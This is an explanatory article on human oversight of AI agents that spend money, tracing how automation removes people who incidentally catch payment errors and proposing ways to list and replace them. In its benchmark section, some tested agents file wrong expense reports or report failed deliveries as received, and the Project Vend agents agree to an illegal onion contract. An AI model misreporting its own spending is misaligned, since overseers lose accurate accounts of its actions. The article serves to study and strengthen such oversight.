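# Human oversight of AI systems that spend money: how errors stop being noticed and how to make them visible again

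## How AI systems spend money, and whose hands payments used to pass through

A spending agent is an AI system that can make a payment, or commit its owner to one, without a person carrying out each transaction. In 2026 spending agents buy advertising, rent computers, pay suppliers' bills and shop for households. Human oversight of them means the arrangements that let people find out that a payment was wrong and stop the next one. Companies had such arrangements long before AI, although they wrote little of this down as oversight. A purchase went through several people with ordinary jobs, and any of them might point out that the company already had enough of what it was buying. An agent that does the whole job saves their labour, but it also removes the people who might have noticed a mistake.

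Hui Gong, who works on financial technology at University College London, defines the category in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) as systems that can start or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority, however clever or independent they are. A simple script with access to a wallet may therefore qualify, while a customer-service bot that runs all day without help does not if it cannot create an obligation. This definition suits oversight well because a bad payment instruction changes who owes what straight away, whereas a bad forecast moves no money until somebody acts on it.

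### Four kinds of spending agent

Machines have been spending other people's money in advertising for longer than in any other field. An advertiser that uses Google's automated bidding enters the average price it wants to pay for a sale, say $40, and the software sets a separate bid in every auction for advertising space, just before the advert appears. The advertiser's staff see only totals, not individual bids, and those totals come from Google, which also sells the space and runs the bidding software.

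Cloud providers rent computers to companies over the internet and charge by use. If a company gives a coding agent the credentials to its cloud account and asks for a test on a large dataset, the agent can rent eight graphics processors for the job. At $3 an hour each, processors that stay on from six o'clock on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning cost $1,488. The company owes that money hour by hour, but the bill comes at the end of the month. Advertising has the same gap between spending and paying, so a person who checks only payments sees the spending too late to stop it.

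To pay an invoice, an agent reads the supplier, amount and bank account from an emailed bill, finds the matching order and schedules the transfer. A procurement agent starts earlier, by choosing the supplier and placing the order. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 67% of finance teams run AI in accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers), but only 39% have built the operating model to use it at scale. The 67% probably includes many teams whose software only reads invoices and leaves payment to a clerk.

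Some personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, buy with a card or a digital wallet. A user can ask Muse to find a particular pair of shoes in time for a birthday and then close the app. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse can check sizes, compare delivery estimates and prepare the order by itself, but must return to the user at the checkout. On some sites it can pay with a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase and keeps the real card number hidden from the agent.

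### What the agent pays out, and what it costs to run

Every AI agent that spends money has two kinds of cost. The first is the money it pays to others, such as an advertising site, a supplier or a shoe shop. The second is the cost of running the agent, mainly the computing that a language model uses each time it reads a page or plans a step. Providers commonly charge for this computing by the token, a small unit of text. Gong warns against confusing computing cost with financial settlement, which is easy to do because "token" can also mean a unit of cryptocurrency or another digital asset that an agent might pay with.

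Both streams of spending need watching because monitoring one may reveal little about errors in the other. An agent stuck on a broken checkout page can retry all night, buy nothing and run up a large computing bill. An agent that pays a supplier twice may use only a few cents of computing.

Payments to outside parties and running costs sometimes overlap. Gong describes agents that pay per request for data or for another system's services to finish their own task. A company that hasn't decided which of the two reports should include this spending may leave it out of both.

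A hypothetical firm's spending agent makes 12,000 payments a month worth $600,000, an average of $50 each. Sixty of them are wrong, because they go to the wrong party, are for the wrong amount, or buy something the firm didn't need. That is one in 200, or about two a day. If the wrong payments are of average size, they total $3,000 a month. These figures are invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own error rate.

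Suppose the example firm's agent uses 40 cents of computing for each payment. Running it then costs $4,800 a month, more than all the wrong payments together. If a fault made the agent do every task twice before paying once, the firm would spend another $4,800 a month on computing, and the extra spending would not appear in any list of payments.

### One purchase by hand

Before it had an agent, the example firm bought twelve batteries for its handheld warehouse barcode scanners at $40 each, for a total of $480.

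The warehouse supervisor requested the batteries because the scanners had been running out of power in the middle of the afternoon. The supervisor knew how many scanners there were and which model. The department head checked the price and the remaining budget before approving the request, and also happened to know whether the firm was about to replace the scanners. A buyer in the purchasing office, who had ordered batteries before and had a fair idea of what they cost, then sent the order to a supplier.

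When the box came, a receiving clerk at the loading dock opened it, counted the batteries and wrote down what was there. The supplier's invoice went to a clerk in accounts payable, who checked that it agreed with the order and the dock's record, which accountants call three-way matching. A finance manager released the day's payments at the bank and saw a name, an amount and an account number for each one. At the end of the month a bookkeeper did the reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same spending, in this case the bank's statement and the firm's ledger.

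The $480 purchase involves seven people. A small business might split the same jobs among three or four, and in a very small one the owner does them all. The example firm is large enough to keep the jobs separate, and it does so partly to follow segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve, pay for and record the same purchase. The rule's main purpose is to prevent fraud, because a thief would need an accomplice. As a side effect, several people with different knowledge look at the same battery purchase.

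A watcher is anyone whose position lets them notice that a payment, or a pattern of payments, is wrong. An incidental watcher notices errors while doing other work, without being assigned to look for them. The receiving clerk, for example, is there to get boxes off the dock and notices in the process that the batteries are the wrong shape. An assigned watcher's stated job is to monitor or review the spending agent, so a purchase made by hand has no assigned watcher.

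The department head and the bookkeeper are harder to classify, since checking is part of their job. But much of what they might catch lies outside the formal check. For example, no form requires the department head to consider whether new scanners are due in the spring.

### The same purchase with an agent

The example firm now lets its agent buy anything under $500 without asking. The batteries come in just below that.

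| Stage | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The supervisor asks for twelve batteries | The agent reads a fault report about the scanners and opens a request |
| Approval | The department head signs | The order is under $500 and needs no signature |
| Order | The buyer orders from a supplier | The agent picks a supplier and orders on its website |
| Receipt | The receiving clerk counts the batteries against the order | The clerk opens the box and scans a label, and may never see the order |
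| Invoice | The accounts payable clerk compares three documents | The agent compares the invoice with its own order and the label scan |
| Payment | The finance manager releases the money | The agent pays with a virtual card |
| Reconciliation | The bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the ledger | Software matches the bank's list to entries that the agent wrote |

Five of the seven people no longer see the purchase: the department head, the buyer, the accounts payable clerk, the finance manager and the bookkeeper. The receiving clerk still sees the box, and the supervisor eventually sees the batteries if someone brings them over.

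Suppose the agent misread the fault report and ordered batteries for an older scanner. The order, invoice, payment and box label all match because they all follow from the same misreading. The supervisor may notice the mistake when a battery doesn't fit. But the supervisor never asked for these batteries, and could reasonably assume they are for another department and put them on a shelf.

Segregation of duties has also disappeared, though nobody decided to drop it. One system requests, pays and records, and the $500 rule replaces the approval. Gong lists what a market needs to know once software can start a payment: who authorised it, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service was delivered, and how someone could reconstruct the transaction. When people made the purchase by hand, a particular person could answer most of those questions from memory. Gong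 adds that the agent may itself depend on a language model, a data provider and a wallet operator, each run by a different company. Establishing that the firm authorised the agent to buy things is therefore not enough, because any step along that chain might have gone beyond what the firm wanted.

Companies can put a person back into the payment process in two basic ways. One is an approval gate, which holds a payment until a person or a second system allows it. The other is supervision, where the agent keeps spending while somebody watches totals, logs or samples and steps in when something looks wrong. Muse uses some of each. Every purchase needs its own approval, even when the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card, but the searching beforehand runs unattended, with an activity log and a button to stop the task.

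Approval gates and supervision of a running system differ most when the person responsible isn't paying attention. If the approver at a gate steps away, the payment waits, whereas a running system keeps spending when its supervisor steps away. However, the approver at a gate sees only what the agent puts forward. In GeekRadar's example of the birthday shoes, the total looks sensible even though the size is wrong. A person picking the size by hand would have caught the error.

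### How far adoption has gone

The most detailed recent figures on companies come from a survey that the consultancy Bain & Company published in November 2026. It covered 150 chief financial officers and other senior finance leaders in North America and Europe, all at organisations with yearly revenue above $1 billion. In *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, Gutierrez (2026) presented the findings for Bain as a case of financial controls struggling to keep up with agents that make spending decisions in real time. Bain has an interest in this conclusion because it sells advice on the subject to finance chiefs who feel they are losing control.

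*Agentic AI is spending your clients' money* (Randall, 2026) reports that 77% of the finance leaders surveyed had already met unexpected costs from AI agents, yet only 17% were very or extremely concerned about their ability to control that spending. Among companies piloting or deploying agents, 10% captured nearly all the related spending in formal cost reports. Just 16% could forecast the next quarter's costs to within 10%, and 8% were very confident that they could account for all use of agents, including tools employees had adopted without central approval.

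Most of this concerns what agents cost to run. It is decent evidence that large companies have trouble seeing even what a handful of technology suppliers charge them. It is much weaker evidence about payments to everyone else, and it doesn't show how often agents overpay suppliers.

Bain's figures on human review bear more directly on payments. Among companies with deployed agents, 87% require a person to review consequential actions or anything above a set threshold of risk or spending, and 9% let agents operate mostly or fully on their own. (Spending limits are less common: 30% of respondents have fully established them, and 17% can slow or stop an agent automatically when it reaches one.)

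How much protection the 87% represents depends on the threshold. The example firm can make at most 1,200 payments of $500 or more a month, because 1,200 payments of $500 use up its whole $600,000. At least 10,800 of its 12,000 payments therefore fall below a $500 threshold, and no person looks at them unless the rule picks out small payments for some other reason. The firm could truthfully tick Bain's box while people saw at most a tenth of its payments.

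Companies are also under pressure to reduce human involvement, some of it from Bain. An earlier Bain survey in 2026 covered 951 companies. Of those that measured their savings from AI, nearly 40% had saved less than 10%, while the most common target was 11% to 20%. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* reports that Bain attributed this partly to too much human involvement and found that only 7% ran fully autonomous agents. Bain has also told companies that finance chiefs can't see what their agents spend. Both findings may well be true, but a company that responds to the first by removing reviewers makes that spending even harder to see, unless it puts something in their place.

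Households came to this later, but quickly. By September 2026, Meta's Muse could browse, choose and check out for a shopper, although most consumers said they did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, take standing assignments. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

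On 13 November OpenAI gave its Dots agents a way to pay. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a wallet that keeps the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. At first only American subscribers to the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, could use the wallet. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Plus subscribers in the United States can now approve purchases through the wallet too, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Some sellers have resisted shopping agents. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on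 its site and that United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November.

For now, both of these consumer products require the user to approve each purchase. In the launch statement that Steele quotes, OpenAI says it expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, approving them in advance by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. *Your money, their agent*, by KPMG, another firm that advises on such systems, describes a hypothetical day in which an agent handles money without anyone tapping a button: it moves $500 into a money market fund when the market passes a set level, pays a contractor after checking photographs of the finished job, and sends a friend $50 when a taxi receipt arrives by email.

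A household has no receiving clerk or bookkeeper. The same person used to choose the shoes, pay for them, open the parcel and read the card statement, and so did all the checking. When that person approves an AI system's purchases in advance, they still open the parcel but may have no other reason to look at the payment until the statement comes.

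## List who notices errors now, before the work is automated

A company that plans to hand its purchasing to a spending agent should first write down who notices wrong payments today. Most of these people wouldn't say they check anything, and their job descriptions don't mention it. The company has to ask them while they still do the work, because afterwards they will leave or forget what they used to notice. The best studies of this kind of noticing come from ships and a railway control room, where researchers watched and recorded people at work.

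### How people catch errors they were not looking for

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, studied the teams that navigate large naval ships. One person can navigate on the open sea, but near a harbour the calculations may be too much for one person, so several people share them. Bearing observers look at landmarks through a telescopic sight and report the direction of each as a three-digit number. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. Two lines are enough to fix the ship's position, but the plotter always draws three, which cross in a small triangle. If one of the numbers is wrong, the triangle is larger.

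In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins report that the navigation teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them, so their navigation looked fine from outside. They conclude that to notice an error, a person needs access to the faulty work or some trace of it, enough knowledge to expect a particular result, attention to spare, and a perspective from which the error looks wrong.

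It is easy to overlook that people who handle the same information can notice different errors because they use it differently. A bearing may be only three digits on a scale to the observer who reads it, but the plotter uses it as a direction. Observers often passed on wrong bearings that they could have recognised if they had thought of them as directions. Similarly, an accounts payable clerk who reads "$480, twelve batteries" on an invoice sees that the price matches the order, while the warehouse supervisor sees that the batteries are for a scanner the firm threw out last year.

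Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of other people's work that someone can see or hear. A sailor can correct only the errors that fall within it. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter Hutchins published in 1990, adds that team members understand each other's work because they have held each other's positions. Sailors start by taking sightings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives the numbers once produced them and can often guess what went wrong, though nobody seems to have planned it this way.

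In one exchange that Seifert and Hutchins recorded, a novice had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by four o'clock. He measured four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance and marked the spot. A more experienced sailor who was watching pointed out that the ship could not sail that far and be back in time. The novice had measured correctly, so someone checking only his arithmetic would have missed the error.

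Christian Heath and Paul Luff found something similar in the control rooms of the London Underground. In *Collaboration and control* (1992), they set out to describe the unwritten ways staff keep each other informed. On the Bakerloo line, a controller, who keeps the trains spaced to the timetable, shares a desk with an information assistant. According to AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of an earlier paper by Heath and Luff, each overhears the other's phone calls and infers what is happening on the line. The controller mutters numbers while changing the timetable, which lets the assistant follow.

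They also correct each other, mostly without saying so. In one episode, the controller was on the phone and ignoring a crisis on the line, so the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor to attract the controller's attention. Heath and Luff warned that giving each person a separate display would weaken this kind of signal.

Colleagues in that room could step in while a decision was still being made. A spending agent picks a supplier without a phone call that anyone could overhear. It may log its steps, but people see them only if they open the log.

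### What workers stopped perceiving after computerisation

Shoshana Zuboff studied what happens when work that people used to see and touch moves onto a screen. For her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, she visited three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company, among other workplaces (The Christian Science Monitor, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*). According to passages collected in Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, workers who moved to computer controls felt at first that they could no longer see or touch their work, and operators mistrusted the data in front of them. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, Woudhuysen's critical review of the book, describes pulp mill operators who used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked. An engineer there explained that operators had to look at a dash on the screen and picture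 a large room full of pulp.

The example closest to payments comes from a banker who told Zuboff, "With the manual systems, we had a smell for errors." He thought the people with this sense were disappearing.

*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) reported similar experiences in banks and offices some years earlier. A regional bank auditor used to travel to the branches, talk to people and examine the books. Once the figures came to him on a screen, he had to imagine how each branch worked, and he no longer felt that he was auditing. A bank manager observed that new staff had never seen the manual procedures and understood the business less well. A company may therefore twice lose people who happen to notice errors, first when existing staff stop seeing the work and again when their successors arrive without ever having done it.

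At a chain of discount stores, a new computer system assigned accounts to bill collectors at random, so the collectors could no longer get to know any of the accounts. Some kept up by entering work they hadn't done. Their managers then saw high productivity figures that didn't match the month's revenue. Anyone who looked only at the system would have thought collections were going well.

All of this comes from people describing their own work, and people who have lost a skill they were proud of may overrate what it did for their employer. Interviews can't show whether the mills or the banks made more errors afterwards. Some clerks in the 1988 book thought the new system made mistakes unlikely, and Zuboff argued that computers can reveal what used to be obscure. A spending agent's log might let one person search all 12,000 of the example firm's monthly payments, which no clerk could do on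 paper, but that person has to know what to search for.

Noticing an error doesn't help if the person who notices it tells no one. An office worker told Zuboff that correcting a mistake in the computer took so much red tape that "you tend to let it go". The list therefore has to record whom each person would tell about an error and how much trouble reporting it would be.

### How companies find out about fraud

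The best large dataset on who speaks up concerns employees who steal from their employers. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The table shows the main ways these frauds were first detected.

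| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| By accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employee tips started about 24% of all cases, eight times as many as automated monitoring. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition for thirty years, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, although around half of companies now monitor their data proactively.

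Most incidental watching is probably counted under tips rather than in the 4% found by accident. A clerk who spots an odd invoice while filing and mentions it to a supervisor has given a tip. So has a customer who complains about a payment that never reached their account.

These shares cover only frauds that someone detected and an ACFE member then investigated. If monitoring software blocks a false invoice on the first attempt, there may be nothing left to investigate, so 3% may well understate how much fraud monitoring stops.

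Fraud also differs from machine error in two ways, one that makes machine error harder to notice and one that makes it easier. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. Colleagues can notice such behaviour, but an agent that orders the wrong batteries gives them no such clue. However, all but 11% of the fraud cases involved concealment. An agent that has misread a fault report usually hasn't falsified anything, so anyone who compares the batteries with the scanner can see the mistake.

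The study is better evidence of where warnings come from than of what share of an agent's errors tips will find, so it would be wrong to predict 43%. A large share of the warnings came from people outside the finance department and outside the company, whom a firm could easily leave off a list of its controls.

### Citigroup, the onion contract and MiDAS

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). A payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit went through, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

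Citi has not confirmed the amount. It told Estrada that a payment of this size could not have left the bank, and that its "detective controls" had promptly found the error. If so, the third employee may have been doing an assigned check, and the case would not be an example of incidental watching. It would still show that noticing an error depends on what a person is looking at. The two employees who missed it were looking at the transaction, while the third was looking at balances, where $81 trillion is harder to overlook. Citi concluded that it should keep replacing manual processes with automated ones. That makes sense for the typing error, but it doesn't justify having fewer people look at the totals.

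A second checker adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's office run by an AI agent called Claudius, with another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem. The manager drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Then another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan.

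Both agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why the manager shared so many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The employee who objected happened to know an obscure law. Just as important, colleagues could follow the shop's activity in the company's chat system, and many did because they enjoyed trying to trick it. An ordinary firm's agent, negotiating with a supplier by email, would not have colleagues watching it like this. One error caught under these conditions is weak evidence of how often a person would step in elsewhere.

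Michigan's unemployment agency made enough automated decisions to allow a comparison of rates. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), the system was meant to save money, partly by removing human review from the claims process. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

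| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, which then referred the case to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The computer on its own therefore made about 34,000 findings of fraud that a later review did not uphold. A higher error rate of 93% is often quoted, for instance in Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

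In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, so a reversal did not usually mean that the agency had owed the person the money. The investigators also cannot be credited with the whole gap between 85% and 44%, because the agency did not refer cases at random, and the referred cases may have been stronger from the start.

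Even so, 44% is a terrible rate for cases that involved staff. An earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain it. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases, and 72% of the reversals were made because it had averaged people's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first half of a thirteen-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining weeks. The average is $500 for every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming.

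Staff had access to these cases and presumably paid them some attention, but the results looked normal to them because averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. The claimants knew which weeks they had worked, and their employers could have looked it up. The agency changed the system in 2015, only after years of public criticism. Carr describes people losing their homes and going bankrupt in the meantime. About 40,000 people faced false accusations. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them.

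### Drawing up the list

A firm's past corrections are a better starting point than its organisation chart. The example firm can collect a year's records of credit notes, returned goods, cancelled orders and reversed entries, and ask who first noticed each problem and what they were doing at the time. It should then follow one ordinary purchase of each kind from start to finish, and ask everyone who comes into contact with it what would make them stop and who they would tell. For the scanner batteries, the answers might look like this.

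| Step | Who sees it now | What they would find odd | Whom they would tell | What replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Warehouse supervisor | Batteries for a scanner the firm no longer uses | Department head | A message asking the supervisor to confirm the scanner model |
| Approval | Department head | New batteries just before the firm replaces its scanners | Supervisor | A weekly list of the department's purchases |
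| Order | Buyer | A price far above last time, or an unfamiliar supplier | Department head | Software that compares prices; nobody yet for the supplier |
| Receipt | Receiving clerk | The wrong shape or number, or a box that nobody expects | Buyer | The clerk stays, and sees the order again |
| Invoice | Accounts payable clerk | A second bill for one delivery, or a new bank account | Buyer, or the supplier by phone | Software for duplicates; a person still phones about new accounts |
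| Payment | Finance manager | An unusually large total for the day | Accounts payable clerk | An alert on the daily total |
| Reconciliation | Bookkeeper | A charge that matches no entry | Finance manager | A comparison with records that the agent did not write |
| Use | Warehouse staff | Batteries that don't fit, or too many on the shelf | Supervisor | They stay, but need to know who answers for the agent's orders |
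| After payment | Supplier | The same invoice paid twice | Accounts payable clerk | Nobody, unless the supplier can still reach a person |

The last column is the most useful, particularly where the entry is "nobody". Software can take over checks that someone can write down, such as looking for duplicates, but it can't replace the department head's knowledge that new scanners are due in the spring unless someone has put that plan where the agent or a reviewer will find it. It is also easy to fill the column with replacements that don't work, such as a weekly list that the department head doesn't read.

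Counting the errors each person noticed helps the firm decide which gaps to deal with first. Suppose it traces 50 purchasing errors that people corrected before the agent arrived. The accounts payable clerk noticed 14 of them, the receiving clerk 12, warehouse staff 8, the buyer 7, suppliers 5, the bookkeeper 3 and the department head 1. With the agent in place, the accounts payable clerk, buyer, bookkeeper and department head no longer see the purchase. Together they noticed 25 of the 50 errors. If the receiving clerk needs the order to recognise a wrong delivery, the figure rises to 37. Somebody else might have caught some of these errors later, but the firm shouldn't rely on that.

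Like the fraud study, this tally misses errors that nobody caught. It also undercounts mistakes that people stop early. When the department head turns down a pointless request, the firm buys nothing and has nothing to correct, so the single error in the department head's row probably understates what the firm will lose by automating the work.

### Are incidental watchers worth replacing?

A finance director could fairly object that people who notice errors incidentally were never very good at catching them. They are also slow. Frauds revealed by tips had typically run for twelve months, compared with seven for those found by automated monitoring. Seifert and Hutchins add that a heavy workload can cause more errors while leaving people less attention for noticing them. Incidental watchers may therefore fail when a company needs them most.

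Their time is also expensive. If each of the seven people who handle a purchase at the example firm spends five minutes on it, at $30 an hour, their time costs $17.50 a purchase, or $210,000 a month for 12,000 purchases. The agent's wrong payments come to $3,000 a month, so no company would hire seven people just to look for errors.

But nobody hired them to notice errors. The $210,000 was for ordering, counting and paying, and the noticing came free. A company that automates the work can keep nearly all of that saving and still ask what it would cost to replace the noticing. At the same wage, $3,000 buys 100 hours a month. That is a sensible limit on spending to catch ordinary errors, though a mistake that repeats or grows could justify more.

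Unreliable watchers can also form a fairly reliable group. If each of the seven independently catches 30% of wrong purchases, together they catch about 92%, and about five of sixty errors get through. With only two of them left, the share caught falls to 51%, and about 29 errors get through. Real watchers are less independent. Michigan's staff all worked under the same faulty rule, and at Citigroup two people in a row missed the same entry. Even so, removing several people who each catch few errors can let many more through.

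Some ships appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and watches the team for errors. Seifert and Hutchins found that this worked but had two drawbacks. The team often learned of an error later than it could have, and it lost the help of a capable navigator. A company that assigns someone to watch its agent should expect a similar delay, because that person will usually see purchases only after the agent has made them.

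Giving more information to the people who still handle the goods is often cheaper. Suppose 3,000 of the example firm's monthly purchases arrive as boxes, and the receiving clerk spends twenty seconds comparing each one with its order. That takes about 17 hours and costs $500 a month. If the average wrong purchase costs $50, the firm recovers the $500 when the clerk catches ten more of them a month and the suppliers take the goods back.

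## Find out which spending errors the system makes and which would go unseen

A list of who notices errors is of limited use until the firm also knows which errors its agent makes. The best data on error rates so far come from a benchmark of November 2026, in which agents spent a few cents at a time under controlled conditions. AI agents also do the buying for a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These businesses provide no error rates, but they give a better idea of which mistakes get noticed, because people there unpack whatever the agents order.

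### A test with real payments

Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave twelve AI models a wallet and told them to buy the information they needed to answer financial questions. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions with live data. In both sets, the models spent real money in USDC, a digital token that stands for one dollar, and could not reverse a payment.

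In one payment task, the agent had to value three fictional companies, work out the profit on three bets and report what it had spent on data. It had 2.4 cents to spend and chose its own sellers. Before paying, it could compare a quote with the seller's listed price, check whether the quote had expired and look through its own earlier purchases. Software then compared the settled payments with the quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report, so the agent could not pass just by writing a neat report.

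All twelve models managed a simple version of the job. They bought the same two share prices and two company filings for 3 cents and got the valuation right. The models differed mostly when sellers cheated, as these results for seven of them show.

| Model | All payment tasks (80) | Calculation and accounting (27) | Tight budgets (27) | Dishonest sellers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
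| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 22 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 24 | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 14 | 20 | 2 |

Of the 960 payment runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those involved a payment or budget error. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Quotes above the listed price fooled them less often, in 60 of 343 cases. These two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a dishonest seller succeeded.

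Chen and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by their main fault. The right-hand column below, inferred from their descriptions, lists what a reviewer would have to look at to notice each fault.

| Main fault | Runs | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice for the same thing | 55 | The agent's earlier payments |
| Paid more than the listed price | 55 | The seller's price list |
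| Gave a wrong final answer | 25 | The right answer |
| Used wrong or untraceable data, or reported a failed delivery as received | 12 | The delivery itself |
| Accepted an expired quote or an unapproved seller | 10 | The quote and the list of approved sellers |
| Filed a wrong expense report | 10 | A payment record that the agent did not write |
| Did not finish | 8 | The missing result |

A person who sees only a bank statement could find the double payments but would struggle to find nearly any other error. An inflated price, for example, looks like any other price there. Simple software could catch most double payments and inflated prices before the money leaves, by searching the receipts for the same item and comparing each quote with the price list. Chen and colleagues recommend such checks. The price check works less well for a supplier that negotiates prices and publishes no list.

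### How a tenth of a cent becomes a lost run

The benchmark's headline figure is the estimated waste in every $100 an agent spends. It counts everything a run costs, both the data the agent buys and the computing it uses. If a payment run fails, its whole cost counts as waste. A research answer that earns 80 marks out of 100 wastes 20% of its cost. Chen and colleagues work out the wasted share of all payment costs and the wasted share of all research costs, then give each half the weight:

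waste per $100 = 50 × (wasted share of payment costs) + 50 × (wasted share of research costs)

Because the benchmark counts the whole cost of a failed run as lost, a small error can register as a much larger loss. In the task with the three companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each made twelve purchases at a tenth of a cent apiece when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for a full cent, and passed after spending a total of 2.2 cents. Sonnet paid the same seller another tenth of a cent and failed after spending a total of 1.3 cents. Sonnet's payment runs cost 43.6 cents on average, mostly for computing, so if this run was typical, the benchmark counted more than 400 times the duplicate charge as lost.

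Being this strict can reasonably be defended. When the test budget is 2 cents, the size of an error is mostly accidental, and an agent that pays whenever a seller asks again shouldn't be handling larger bills. (The failed run also cost less, so a manager who compared the two data bills would have preferred Sonnet.) But the measure converts failures into dollars, which a reader could easily mistake for money that went to cheats.

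Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors and had the lowest waste of the twelve, but it still wasted $21.00 per $100. Research answers that missed marks account for $19.60 of that, nearly all of it spent on computing. GPT-6 Luna had the highest waste, $70.80 per $100. However, a research question cost $2.21 with Fable and less than 3 cents with GPT-6 Luna, so by the benchmark's rule Fable wasted about 87 cents on an average question and GPT-6 Luna under 2 cents. Neither figure includes what it would cost a client to act on a wrong answer, which could be far more.

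For a firm that mostly wants invoices paid, the failure counts are therefore more useful than the waste figure. Even the ranking by waste depends on the mix of work. Fable has the least waste when payment work makes up less than about 83% of spending, GPT-6.1 Sol has the least from there to 97%, and GPT-6 Astra has the least above 97%.

The benchmark has other limits. Its budgets were only a few cents, so it can't show whether a model takes more care over a $5,000 invoice. The simulated sellers all shared one receiving wallet, which probably removed a clue that a buyer would have in a real market. Each model attempted each task once, so the results don't show how often it would fail the same task over repeated attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the twelve models tested, gave the research answers their initial scores, though people then reviewed every score. The three researchers work for BlockRun,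 which runs the gateway that connected the agents to their models and has a commercial interest in agents that buy things.

### A shop and a café with real suppliers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see what happens. It opened a shop called Andon Market on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to an agent named Luna and told it to turn a profit. (This Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude and is unrelated to GPT-6 Luna.) The agent found painters, hired staff and chose the stock.

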